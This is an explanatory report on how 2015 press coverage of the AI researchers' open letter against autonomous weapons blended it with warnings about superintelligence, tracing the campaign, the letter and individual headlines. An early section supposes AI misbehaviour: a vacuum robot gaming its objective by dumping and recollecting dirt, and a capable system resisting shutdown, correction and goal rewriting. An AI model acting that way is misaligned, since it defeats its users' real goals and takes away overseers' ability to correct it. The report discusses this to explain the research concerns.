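# How 2015 "killer robot" coverage mixed the campaign against autonomous weapons with warnings about superintelligence

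## Two different concerns about AI before July 2015

"Killer robots" is the popular name for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated them. Those whose targets include people are usually called lethal autonomous weapons. Non-governmental organisations have campaigned for a treaty against them since 2013, and states have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014. In the same years, a second worry about AI became widely known. Some scientists and philosophers feared that researchers might one day build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and be unable to control it.

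On 28 July 2015, a group of AI researchers announced an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Many news reports on this "July letter" carried pictures from the *Terminator* films and older remarks by the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking about superintelligent AI ending humanity. Judging whether mixing these two concerns did any damage requires knowing how they differ and how much they had come to share before the July letter.

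### A quadcopter and a vacuum cleaner

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped launch the July letter, described the weapon that worries him most in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022). It is a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. Because nobody has to supervise each one, an attacker could release a million at once from a shipping container. In an example Russell calls speculative, a commander programs such a swarm to kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city. The commander chooses the category of victim, while the software selects the individuals from camera images the commander never sees, and that is all "autonomous" means here. Russell compares it to a chess program, whose author presses "start" but does not pick the moves, and says the machine has "no evil intent, no self-awareness".

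A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the second concern. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) discusses a textbook example in which the robot is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Engineers can sometimes prove that if a machine's environment satisfies assumptions φ, then its behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The vacuum cleaner satisfies ψ, but ψ specifies how much dirt is collected when it should specify the state of the floor. No further theorem could have caught this mistake, because what we actually want has no separate formal definition against which ψ could be checked.

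In a living room, the mistake wastes some electricity. Russell and his co-authors, drawing on earlier work, explain why an equally faulty objective might be hard to correct in a system that can plan across many domains better than people can. Whatever its task, a system that stops running will not finish it, so avoiding shutdown is a natural subgoal. So is acquiring things that help with almost any task, such as information and freedom of action. People who noticed the error and tried to deactivate the system or rewrite its goal would be obstacles to its existing goal. An AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend is misaligned, and some researchers regard misalignment in a superintelligence as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

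### Where the two concerns part

The two concerns differ in whether anyone has to intend the harm. With the quadcopters, a person wants people dead and uses the machines to kill them. With the misaligned system, the makers may have wanted something benign, and the harm comes from the gap between what they wrote down and what they meant. Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek made the distinction in terms of control in a joint article for The Independent in May 2014. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on "who controls it", and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

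Accidental targeting, one part of the weapons debate, does not fit this distinction neatly. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell for support and raised the possibility that robots would accidentally target children playing with toy guns. Such a death would be unintended, which makes it more like the vacuum cleaner's error than a massacre. Russell came to think that emphasising accidental targeting was a strategic mistake, because it diverted attention from how large numbers of cheap weapons would affect warfare and the balance of power.

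The two concerns also differ in what counts as failure. The swarm attack is a success for the commander, even if the technology is unimpressive. Russell notes that a weapon that works 80% of the time is adequate by military standards, and that an attacker who wants better odds can send three. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, applied a legal test. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. *Losing Humanity* argued that a robot could not do this, because telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding what the person intends. It also argued that nobody could satisfactorily be held responsible for an unlawful killing, because holding the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable would be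 difficult and arguably unfair, and a court cannot punish the robot.

A misaligned system fails when its behaviour departs from what people wanted, even if it meets every formal requirement. Progress on one problem therefore does not necessarily help with the other. A technique that made machines do exactly what their operators want would do much to solve the problem of the faulty objective, but it would also make the quadcopter a better weapon.

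People who worked on both concerns generally expected autonomous weapons to arrive before superintelligence. The 2014 article in The Independent placed the weapons in the "near term" and superintelligence "further ahead". But estimates for the weapons varied widely. Human Rights Watch cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, but also described similar weapons already in service. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which detects and fires on incoming missiles, first went to sea in 1980. Since 2010, South Korea had been testing a sentry robot on its northern border that could detect a person two miles away in daylight. It fired only on a human command, although an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. By 2015, Russell's colleagues in robotics were giving him an estimate of "18 months, tops".

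There was no agreed date for superintelligence. Russell and colleagues claimed only that its probability was not negligible, and that this justified modest spending on research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also quoted a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which in 2009 reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, the rapid and sustained self-improvement by which a machine might reach superintelligence. Yet in January 2015 Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell and a co-chair of that panel, told Popular Science, for *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that mainstream researchers expected human-level intelligence in 10 or 20 years, though not in all its aspects. A reader who compared that figure with the 20 to 30 years in *Losing Humanity* could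 have wrongly concluded that superintelligence was the nearer danger.

The two concerns led to different proposed remedies. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic wanted a binding international treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, along with matching national laws and a professional code of conduct for roboticists. The principle, as Human Rights Watch put it in October 2013, was that a human being should make any decision to use lethal force against another. The proposed remedy for the faulty objective was technical research. Russell and colleagues listed, among other things, methods for inferring what people value from what they do (inverse reinforcement learning), designs that do not resist shutdown or correction ("corrigible" systems), and secure "containers" for systems that nobody yet trusts. The remedies overlapped in places. Musk wanted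 regulators to look at advanced AI as well, and the same research agenda included questions about a weapons ban, such as whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a treaty and whether states could enforce one.

### From *Losing Humanity* to Geneva

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. The report sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on command; one with a human "on the loop" acts by itself, but an operator can override it; one with the human "out of the loop" acts without any human input. The report used "fully autonomous weapon" for the out-of-the-loop kind and for weapons whose overseer has so little control that the oversight is nominal. Oversight can become nominal because an operator of an automatic defence gun may have only half a second to veto a shot, and people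 tend to trust the machine.

Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) read it as in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, though it would last at most ten years and senior officials could waive it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London on 23 April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator. It was a coalition of non-governmental organisations, several of which had been central to the bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. It called for a comprehensive ban by international treaty before anyone deployed the weapons. Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, argued for speed, saying that investment and new military doctrine would soon make the weapons impossible to stop.

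Diplomats soon took up the issue of autonomous weapons. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, recommended national moratoria to the Human Rights Council, according to a memorandum for delegates from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. That November, 117 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The CCW is the UN treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

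Russell addressed the next CCW meeting, in Geneva in 2015, as an AI expert. He had to clarify what "autonomy" meant, say whether the weapons were feasible, and weigh the arguments for and against them. He did not expect moral arguments to move the governments that mattered, so he appealed to self-interest. He argued that small autonomous weapons would become cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction and threaten everyone's security, including that of the great powers. The talk made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela and unpopular with the Americans and the British. AI researchers who supported a treaty concluded that presentations would not be enough, and the July letter followed.

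### From Bostrom's book to the January letter

The idea of runaway machine intelligence dates to 1965, when the mathematician Irving Good suggested that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. The writer Vernor Vinge later called the result a "singularity". The idea came to general notice in 2014 through the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* and some of its famous readers. Digital Trends summarised the book as arguing that machine intelligence could eventually surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth.

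Musk recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August 2014. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced the two messages. In one Musk wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the other he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that on 24 October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". According to a fuller record from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, he leaned towards "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". He then said "With artificial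 intelligence we're summoning the demon", which was the line that newspapers remembered.

Hawking made his best-known statement on AI in a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014: "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", as quoted by AFP in Space Daily (2014). Like Good, he argued that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He had begun by calling the primitive AI of the day very useful. Neither he nor Musk mentioned autonomous weapons in these remarks, and Musk referred to "nukes" only as a comparison of scale.

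The research community's own statement was far milder. On 2 January 2015 about 70 researchers met for three days in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with no reporters present. According to the Cambridge humanities centre CRASSH, CSER and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the meeting, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded it. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* described FLI at the time as a volunteer-run organisation that worked to reduce existential risks. On 11 January FLI announced *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which this report calls the January letter.

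The letter's signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not propose a ban or a pause. The text does not contain the words "weapon" or "superintelligence", and its strongest warning is of "potential pitfalls". Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant partly to calm public talk of superintelligence and raise nearer-term problems, but much of the press reported it as a doomsday warning. Within days Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, with FLI to administer the grants.

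Just over 70 people had signed at the start, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total eventually passed 8,000. The signatories included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the neural-network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and the then president of AAAI, Tom Dietterich. Bostrom, Musk and Hawking also signed. The signatories were a much broader group than the people who feared superintelligence. Selman, who signed, said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us".

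### What they shared by the summer of 2015

Russell was involved in both causes. He sat on a regional committee of Human Rights Watch and had spoken for a weapons treaty in Geneva. He is also listed first among the prominent signatories of the January letter, and he wrote the accompanying research agenda with FLI president Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Hawking had signed an article that discussed both dangers in successive paragraphs. The weapons researchers used FLI, an organisation founded to reduce existential risks, to host the July letter.

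The research agenda treated the two subjects separately. It placed autonomous weapons under short-term questions of law and ethics, citing *Losing Humanity*, and superintelligence under long-term questions of control, citing Bostrom. But Russell and colleagues used the phrase "meaningful human control" both for weapons and for the difficulty of keeping control of very capable AI systems in general. The phrase was an arms-control standard requiring that a person, not a machine, make the decisions that matter in an attack.

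Outside specialist circles, the shared vocabulary was cruder. Human Rights Watch put "killer robots" in the subtitle of its first report, *Losing Humanity*, and in the Campaign's name, always as a synonym for fully autonomous weapons. In ordinary English the phrase describes the Terminator at least as well, and journalists took it that way from the first day. *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), AFP's story on the report, opened with "Hollywood-style robots". Campaigners also drew on films. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, examines science fiction in the Campaign's work and lists in its references a 2014 piece by Mary Wareham on the Campaign's website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

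Reporters referred to the same films when they wrote about superintelligence. AFP likened Hawking's prediction to the *Terminator* scenario in its first report of the BBC interview. Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence*, Ingham and Mollard (2014) introduced his views to AFP's readers by mentioning HAL 9000, *I, Robot* and the Terminator. Musk had written "AI" in August 2014, but the headline of Pasick's article used "robots" instead.

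## What the July 2015 letter said and who stood behind it

The July letter consists of four paragraphs about weapons. Two computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, announced it on 28 July 2015 in Buenos Aires, at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's leading meetings. The letter does not mention superintelligence, but some of its phrases can also be read as referring to it. The organisation that hosted the letter and its most famous signatories were already known for warning that AI might threaten humanity's survival.

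### How the letter came about

Russell recalled in a 2023 interview with Zeta Alpha that Human Rights Watch's first appeal, an email in February 2013, did not convince him. The organisation had spent decades documenting atrocities committed by humans, yet it seemed to be telling him that humans were good on the battlefield and robots were the problem. He also took the claim that robots could not tell civilians from combatants as "sort of an insult" to AI researchers, who he thought could probably solve that problem.

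Russell came to support a ban by thinking about where the technology would lead. He had bought his children radio-controlled quadcopters in China, an inch wide and about $2.50 each, and he could imagine similar weapons attacking in swarms. In the interview, he said he wrote back that he disagreed with Human Rights Watch's arguments but wanted these weapons banned anyway. In his 2022 article, he recalled a milder reply that suggested starting with a professional code of conduct forbidding computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill humans.

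The New Atlantis (2015) published an eyewitness account of Russell's talk to the CCW meeting in Geneva in April 2015. The writer was a delegate of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that wanted a ban. Russell told the diplomats that computers could already recognise faces and a thousand categories of object as well as people could. He regretted that the Terminator had become the symbol of killer robots, because such a bulky machine would be slow and ineffective compared with what engineers could soon build. He also objected that the delegates were discussing only near-term weapons, and said they should ask where an arms race would end and whether anyone wanted to get there.

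As part of that argument, he asked whether, "given long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence", people should begin by arming it. China's delegation made a similar connection at the same meeting, citing warnings by Russell and Hawking about out-of-control "superintelligent" AI. Delegates to the weapons talks had therefore heard the two concerns linked three months before the July letter.

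The other speaker on Russell's panel was Paul Scharre, one of the architects of US policy on autonomous weapons. He acknowledged that opposing systems might interact unpredictably, because states would keep their algorithms secret. He proposed that states negotiate "rules of the road" for armed autonomous systems. The ICRAC delegate asked whether such talks would aim to legalise the weapons as much as to make them safe.

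Russell then put his case in *Nature*. Tegmark (2015) publicised the article on FLI's website on 6 June in *AI Ethics in Nature*. Russell later told Zeta Alpha that the article "became this open letter". He and his colleagues sent a separate letter, from a smaller group of senior scientists, to President Barack Obama and the British prime minister, David Cameron.

Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales, helped lead the publicity. Robohub's *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015) reproduces the press release, which was sent from Sydney, offered interviews with Walsh and described Russell as one of the people behind the drafting. The release is dated 28 July, but its embargo ended on the 27th, so *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) could report the letter in Fortune a day before the press conference.

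### What the signatories claimed

The Campaign's website, Stop Killer Robots (2015), reproduced the full text. The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", where "engage" is the military word for attack. Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet pre-defined criteria and kills them. The definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones whose human operators make all the targeting decisions. A cruise missile flies without a pilot, but, as Russell explained to Zeta Alpha, somebody has chosen the coordinates where it will land. If that person had no good reason to think the target legitimate, a court could convict them of a war crime. The definition therefore depends on who or what picks the target, regardless of how intelligent the machine is.

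The signatories then claimed that deploying such weapons was "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades", a much shorter estimate than the 20 to 30 years Human Rights Watch had cited. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) quotes the passage with added italics.

In *What if*, an essay for the World Economic Forum that September, Russell (2015) gave reasons for both halves of the letter's phrase "practically if not legally". On the practical side, he pointed to two programmes at the US Department of Defense. FLA was to make tiny quadcopters fly unaided at high speed through cities and inside buildings. CODE was to develop teams of aircraft that could carry out every step of a strike, from finding a target to assessing the damage, when enemy jamming had cut them off from their commander. On the legal side, Russell wrote that AI could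 not yet judge whether an attack was militarily necessary, whether a person was a combatant or whether the likely harm to civilians was proportionate.

The letter's main argument, in its longest paragraph, is about an arms race. The signatories mentioned the familiar dispute over robots, which would spare their owner's soldiers but also make it easier to go to war, and then set it aside. "The key question for humanity today", they wrote, was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. They argued that if any major military power pushed ahead, the others would almost certainly follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", a reference to the Soviet-designed assault rifle that spread to wars worldwide. Sooner or later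 they would reach the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them to assassinate people, control a population or kill members of a particular ethnic group.

The letter's argument was much closer to the one Russell made in Geneva than to Human Rights Watch's. *Losing Humanity* argued mainly that robots would fail to distinguish civilians from combatants and that nobody could be held responsible for an unlawful killing, and the signatories made neither claim. They also offered no evidence that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" or its endpoint "obvious".

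Russell and Walsh defended the argument at more length elsewhere. In his launch article for The Conversation, Walsh conceded that a ban would not stop terrorists and warlords, and that a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon. But he argued that they would have to develop the technology themselves, because no manufacturer would sell it to them. He gave the example of blinding lasers, which states banned by a protocol that came into force in 1998. Surgeons still use lasers on eyes, he wrote, but no arms manufacturer sells blinding lasers. In his September essay, Russell wrote that people would certainly modify pizza-delivery drones to drop bombs, but that a small number of home-made drones could not defeat a superpower. He saw the danger in huge numbers of advanced weapons, which take an industry to produce. The case for a ban is therefore stronger against massacres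 by swarm than against single assassinations, although the letter warned of both.

Others thought the weapons might be a good thing. Walsh (2015), in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, reports that the philosopher Jai Galliott called the letter "misguided" and "reckless" and recommended welcoming offensive autonomous weapons. Many supporters argued that the weapons would eventually be more selective than human soldiers and so save civilian lives. Russell replied that this assumed armies would use the weapons only when they would otherwise have sent soldiers. He compared this to assuming that people would use cruise missiles only where they had once used spears. And even if engineers could build a robot that obeyed the laws of war, a dictator would not have to use it lawfully.

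The signatories wanted to protect the reputation of AI as well as the potential victims of the weapons. In the third paragraph they wrote that most AI researchers do not want to build AI weapons, just as most chemists and biologists have no interest in making chemical or biological weapons. Nor do most AI researchers want others to "tarnish their field" by building them and so provoke a "major public backlash against AI" that would deprive society of its benefits. Russell told NPR, in a report carried by GBH (2015), that the idea of robots tracking and killing people was "repulsive" and could turn the public against AI research and robots in general.

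The letter ends with a call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This is narrower and vaguer than Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty against all fully autonomous weapons. The signatories did not say whether their ban should cover development, production, use or all three. They also did not define "offensive", though Walsh explained in The Conversation that armed forces could still protect themselves with any defensive technology they liked. The phrase "beyond meaningful human control" could describe every offensive autonomous weapon or only some of them. If it describes only some, a government could argue that a weapon which picks its own targets within limits set by an officer remains under meaningful control and is allowed.

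The signatories did not mention the United Nations in the letter or say who should adopt the ban. However, the organisers wrote in their press release that the letter "urges the UN" to consider a ban, and CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) announced it as an open letter to the United Nations.

### Superintelligence and the two ambiguous phrases

The full text does not mention superintelligence, misalignment or human extinction. The signatories described no machine that resists being switched off, improves its own design or pursues a goal its makers did not intend. In every harm they listed, someone intends the harm and the weapon works as designed. They came closest to the language of existential risk when they used the word "humanity", which appears once in "the key question for humanity today" and twice in statements about what would or would not benefit it.

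Even so, "beyond meaningful human control" could easily mislead someone who did not know the term. ICRAC had used "meaningful human control" in its arms-control sense in Geneva that April, when it asked governments to require such control "over the use of violence". In that sense, Russell's quadcopters would be beyond meaningful human control even while they did exactly what their commander launched them to do. In ordinary English, something "beyond human control" has escaped the people who were supposed to control it, which is the worry about superintelligence. Only the word "meaningful" points to the technical sense, and a reader can easily miss it.

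Similar wording has caused trouble among governments. Russell told Zeta Alpha in 2023 that about 70 countries had tentatively agreed to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control. He said this seemed to mean weapons that wake up in the morning and decide to start a war, which nobody was talking about building. Humans would give the weapons under discussion a mission, such as entering part of a city and killing anyone they found there. Russell was mocking the agreement, and the governments might have explained it differently. But if he was right, the ban would leave the quadcopters legal.

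"AI arms race" also has two meanings. The signatories wrote "military AI arms race" twice and "global AI arms race" once. Without "military", the phrase could mean a race between countries or companies to build the most capable AI for any purpose. In the letter, the next sentence makes the military meaning clear, because it is about a military power that "pushes ahead with AI weapon development". Anyone who quoted the phrase alone, such as a headline writer, would lose that context.

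The organisers also put the two concerns side by side. In their press release, they invited journalists to a lecture by Russell on 29 July titled "Killer robots, the end of humanity, and all that". The title sounds like a joke, but it presented both subjects to reporters together. In the third paragraph of his article for The Conversation, Walsh wrote that Musk, Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had all recently warned of AI's dangers to mankind. He added that Wozniak thought humans would be fine even if robots took over, because they would become the robots' pets. Russell's September essay was entirely about autonomous weapons, but the World Economic Forum ran it under the title of a conference session, "What if: machines outsmart us all?"

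### The host and the signatories

Reporters gave FLI different amounts of credit for the letter. Huddleston wrote that FLI had released it, and Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban* said FLI had put it together. NPR called FLI the organiser but said the letter was Russell's idea. FLI claimed a smaller role. Its page for the letter, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), listed its contribution as "hosting, signature verification and list management" and sent journalists to Walsh for the press release. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, wrote that FLI had "helped organize" it. These accounts are compatible if Russell supplied the argument, Walsh the publicity, and FLI the website and the lists.

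Hosting the letter was enough to associate FLI's mission with it. Members of the public signed it on the website of an organisation that existed to reduce existential risks and had published the January letter six months earlier. Defense One's *The Scientists and Technologists Who Want To Keep AI Out of Weapons* (2015) described FLI as a group concerned with "making sure humanity stays in charge of our technological future". The description was fair, but beside a demand for human control of weapons it could make the two causes look like one. Even the Campaign's announcement of the letter used a photograph credited to FLI's Puerto Rico meeting, which had preceded the January letter.

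The number of signatures rose quickly, so accounts from different dates give different totals. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reprinted the letter with an early tally, and the copy on the Campaign's website has a later one. Neither is dated, but their totals show roughly where they fall in the sequence of accounts.

| Date | Source | AI and robotics researchers | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
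| 28 July 2015 | Robohub | over 1,000 | nearly 1,000 |
| 29 July 2015 | Tegmark | over 1,700 | over 11,000 |
| Undated | Portside | 2,274 | 12,904 |
| 14 August 2015 | Walsh | more than 2,700 | not given |
| September 2015 | Russell | over 2,800 | not given |
| Undated | Stop Killer Robots | 2,981 | 17,190 |
| 15 January 2016 | Stop Killer Robots | 3,037 | more than 17,000 |
| 2022 | Russell | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 |

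By May 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 34,378 signatures on its page. FLI says in the signatories' list, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), that it checks every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the names.

Researchers made up about half of the signatories in the press release. A day later their share was about 13%, because members of the public had also signed, and it has been close to 15% in later counts. The researchers were a large group for their field, but they had chosen to sign, and nobody counted those who saw the letter and declined. The signatures therefore cannot establish the letter's claim about what "most AI researchers" want.

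The letter had support at the top of the profession. The researchers who signed included 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and 21 of his staff, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* also lists editors of leading AI and robotics journals among the signatories. Researchers did not have to fear superintelligence to sign. Bart Selman, who had called it "not that big of a worry" in January, was among the signatories.

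The organisers listed Hawking and Musk under "Other Endorsers", separate from the researchers, together with Wozniak, the linguist Noam Chomsky, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and, in Portside's copy, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Several of these endorsers had ties to organisations that worked on existential risk. Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Anthony Aguirre were co-founders of FLI, and CSER claimed Hawking and Musk as advisers, along with Russell from the researchers' list. The Campaign's copy of the letter merged the two lists into one alphabetical list of "notable signatories". According to the Campaign, much of the media attention went to Musk, Wozniak, Tallinn, Hawking and Chomsky, none of whom had signed as an AI researcher.

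## How individual news reports joined the two concerns

The reporters discussed here mostly quoted the July letter correctly. They or their editors mixed the two concerns through what they put around the quotations, such as a headline, a film still or a paragraph about what Musk and Hawking had said the year before. People cause all the harm described in the letter, whereas the warnings about superintelligence concern harm caused by the machine itself. A report therefore mixed the concerns if it suggested that the signatories feared the machine.

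### Live Science and the robots that "take over"

On 27 July 2015, Live Science published an article by Tia Ghose headlined "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over, Stephen Hawking & Elon Musk Say". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lists it in *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015). Nothing in the letter that Hawking and Musk signed is about robots taking over. The signatories expected people to misuse the weapons, but the headline doesn't mention those people. Yahoo News and Discovery News carried the article the same day. The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk, Hawking* (2015) reprinted it a day later under a new headline, with a call to "terminate killer robots before they terminate us".

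Ghose began accurately, saying that an arms race in autonomous weapons was almost certain unless nations banned them. In her next sentence, she wrote that the signatories wanted to ban weapons that humans "have no meaningful control over". She presented this as a quotation, but the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2015) has "beyond meaningful human control". That phrase, an arms-control term, was already easy to misread, and Ghose's wording sounds even more like a description of a weapon that has stopped obeying.

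Newcomb (2015) made a bigger change in her ABC News report, *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Want to Save the World From Killer Robots*. In her first sentence, Musk and Hawking warn that weapons with a mind of their own "would not be beneficial for humanity". In the letter, those words describe "a military AI arms race". Newcomb turned a claim about competition between governments into one about weapons with minds, which the quadcopters in the letter do not need. She quoted the whole sentence correctly further down, so a careful reader could have noticed the change.

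Ghose also wrote that, according to the signatories, the risks "could be far greater than those posed by nuclear weapons". The signatories mentioned nuclear weapons three times but never ranked the risks. They called autonomous weapons the third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear arms, said that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, and recalled that physicists had supported a ban on nuclear weapons in space. They did not compare the total damage each could do, though one could argue from the second point that cheap weapons would spread further and do more damage. Ghose's sentence is closer to Musk's tweet of August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", which was about superintelligence, though nothing shows that she had it in mind.

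In the body of her article, Ghose mixed the two concerns most clearly under the subheading "Rise of the machines", which is also the subtitle of the third *Terminator* film. She started with robots taking over human tasks, "from self-driving cars to sex bots". She then wrote that rogue AI threatening humanity had featured in films such as *The Matrix* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and that "these fears" were no longer confined to the screen, because AI researchers had voiced concerns of their own. Her example was a drone that could find and kill people by recognising their faces. "These fears" can only refer to rogue AI, but the drone is not rogue, since somebody has given it the faces. Ghose moved from one concern to the other within three sentences without indicating that the subject had changed.

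After the drone, the Christian Science Monitor article went back to the people who might use the weapons. Ghose wrote that assassins, terrorists "and other bad actors" could buy them on the black market, and she quoted the letter on assassinations and the killing of ethnic groups. Anyone who read the whole article could therefore have worked out what the signatories were arguing. But her last paragraph returned to superintelligence. She wrote that the signatories had warned about the dangers of AI before, since Hawking had said in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and he and Musk had both signed a letter in January.

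Ghose described the January letter as a warning that AI "holds great dangers" unless humanity could ensure that AI systems "will do what we want them to". Russell and colleagues had written that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" while recommending more research. Ghose changed a few words of the quotation, but her framing distorted the letter more, making a mild recommendation sound like an alarming warning. This exaggeration made the July letter look like a follow-up to the January one.

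Live Science also linked to its own older articles in and below the text. One link, just after the account of the letter's launch, led to "Super-Intelligent Machines: 7 Robotic Futures", and another led to "5 Reasons to Fear Robots". The links suggest that Live Science grouped the letter with the subjects of those articles, though they add no claim about the letter itself.

### Karlin Lillington's correction

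The technology writer Karlin Lillington objected to the Live Science headline within days, in her Irish Times article *A very serious issue lies behind the 'killer robots' mockery*. She wrote that it "isn't really what the letter is about at all". The signatories had argued that people or nations would use autonomous weapons for questionable ends, "which is quite different" from warning that robot overlords would subdue humanity.

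Lillington blamed the media first. She thought headline writers were always tempted "to go the Hollywood route", and gave a second example, from the technology site CNET, which had used "Terminator" in a headline about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She also blamed the Campaign for its name. She wrote that "killer robots" would certainly attract more attention than "autonomous weapons", but she was not sure that it helped the cause. She thought the name at best made the public see a serious issue as a "jovial silly season topic", and at worst made some people look forward to a future that resembled their favourite films and games.

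These are two separate complaints. The Live Science headline misinformed readers about what the signatories feared. Lillington thought the name led people to laugh at the weapons or even want them, which someone could do while understanding what the weapons were. She presented this as an impression ("seems to me") and had no evidence about readers. She was also a little unfair to cite the Campaign's name as an example of "the academics themselves" sometimes encouraging the cartoonish treatment. The Campaign was a coalition of non-governmental organisations, although many AI researchers supported its aim, and the phrase "killer robots" does not appear in the July letter.

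Lillington's own article shows how hard the habit was to avoid. The Irish Times illustrated it with a photograph of the mock robot that campaigners had brought to their London launch in 2013, and asked in the caption whether such an image did the cause much good. Lillington also mentioned warnings by Musk and Hawking that AI could develop "beyond human control". But she first explained what the July letter was about, then introduced the warnings with "that said" and placed them "in the past". Readers could learn that both men held both concerns without confusing the two.

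### Headlines on accurate reports

Live Science's headline matched part of its article, but other outlets mixed the two concerns only in the headline. The Boston radio station WBUR broadcast an interview with Toby Walsh, one of the letter's organisers, about the effort to ban the weapons. Its online summary described weapons that operate without human direction and could set off a global arms race, but the title was *Killer Robots Could Destroy Humanity (So Let's Stop That From Happening, OK?)* (2015). CBS San Francisco used nearly the same words and attributed the warning to Musk and Hawking.

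A story from the news agency AP (2015) shows that a report and its headline could be written by different people. AP's text mentions no films and none of the earlier warnings about superintelligence. It covers the arms race, the black market and the argument that robots might save lives on the battlefield, notes that the weapons are still some years away, and explains AI as computers doing tasks such as translation. The Reading Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper, headlined the story "Scientists worry about arms race in artificial intelligence". The trade site R&D World ran the same text at a web address that begins "say no to skynet", which presumably repeats its headline. Skynet is the military computer network in the *Terminator* films that decides to exterminate humanity, so the name brought superintelligence into a story that was otherwise entirely about weapons.

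A headline could also shift the blame from people to machines without mentioning a film. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the Mirror's headline was "Stephen Hawking claims racist killer robots could be used in vicious ethnic cleansing campaigns". The signatories did warn that warlords could use the weapons for ethnic cleansing, and "could be used" implies a human user. But "racist" describes the robots, whereas the hatred described in the letter is the warlords'. The headline also attributed the claim to Hawking alone, although he was one of thousands who endorsed a text that originated with Russell.

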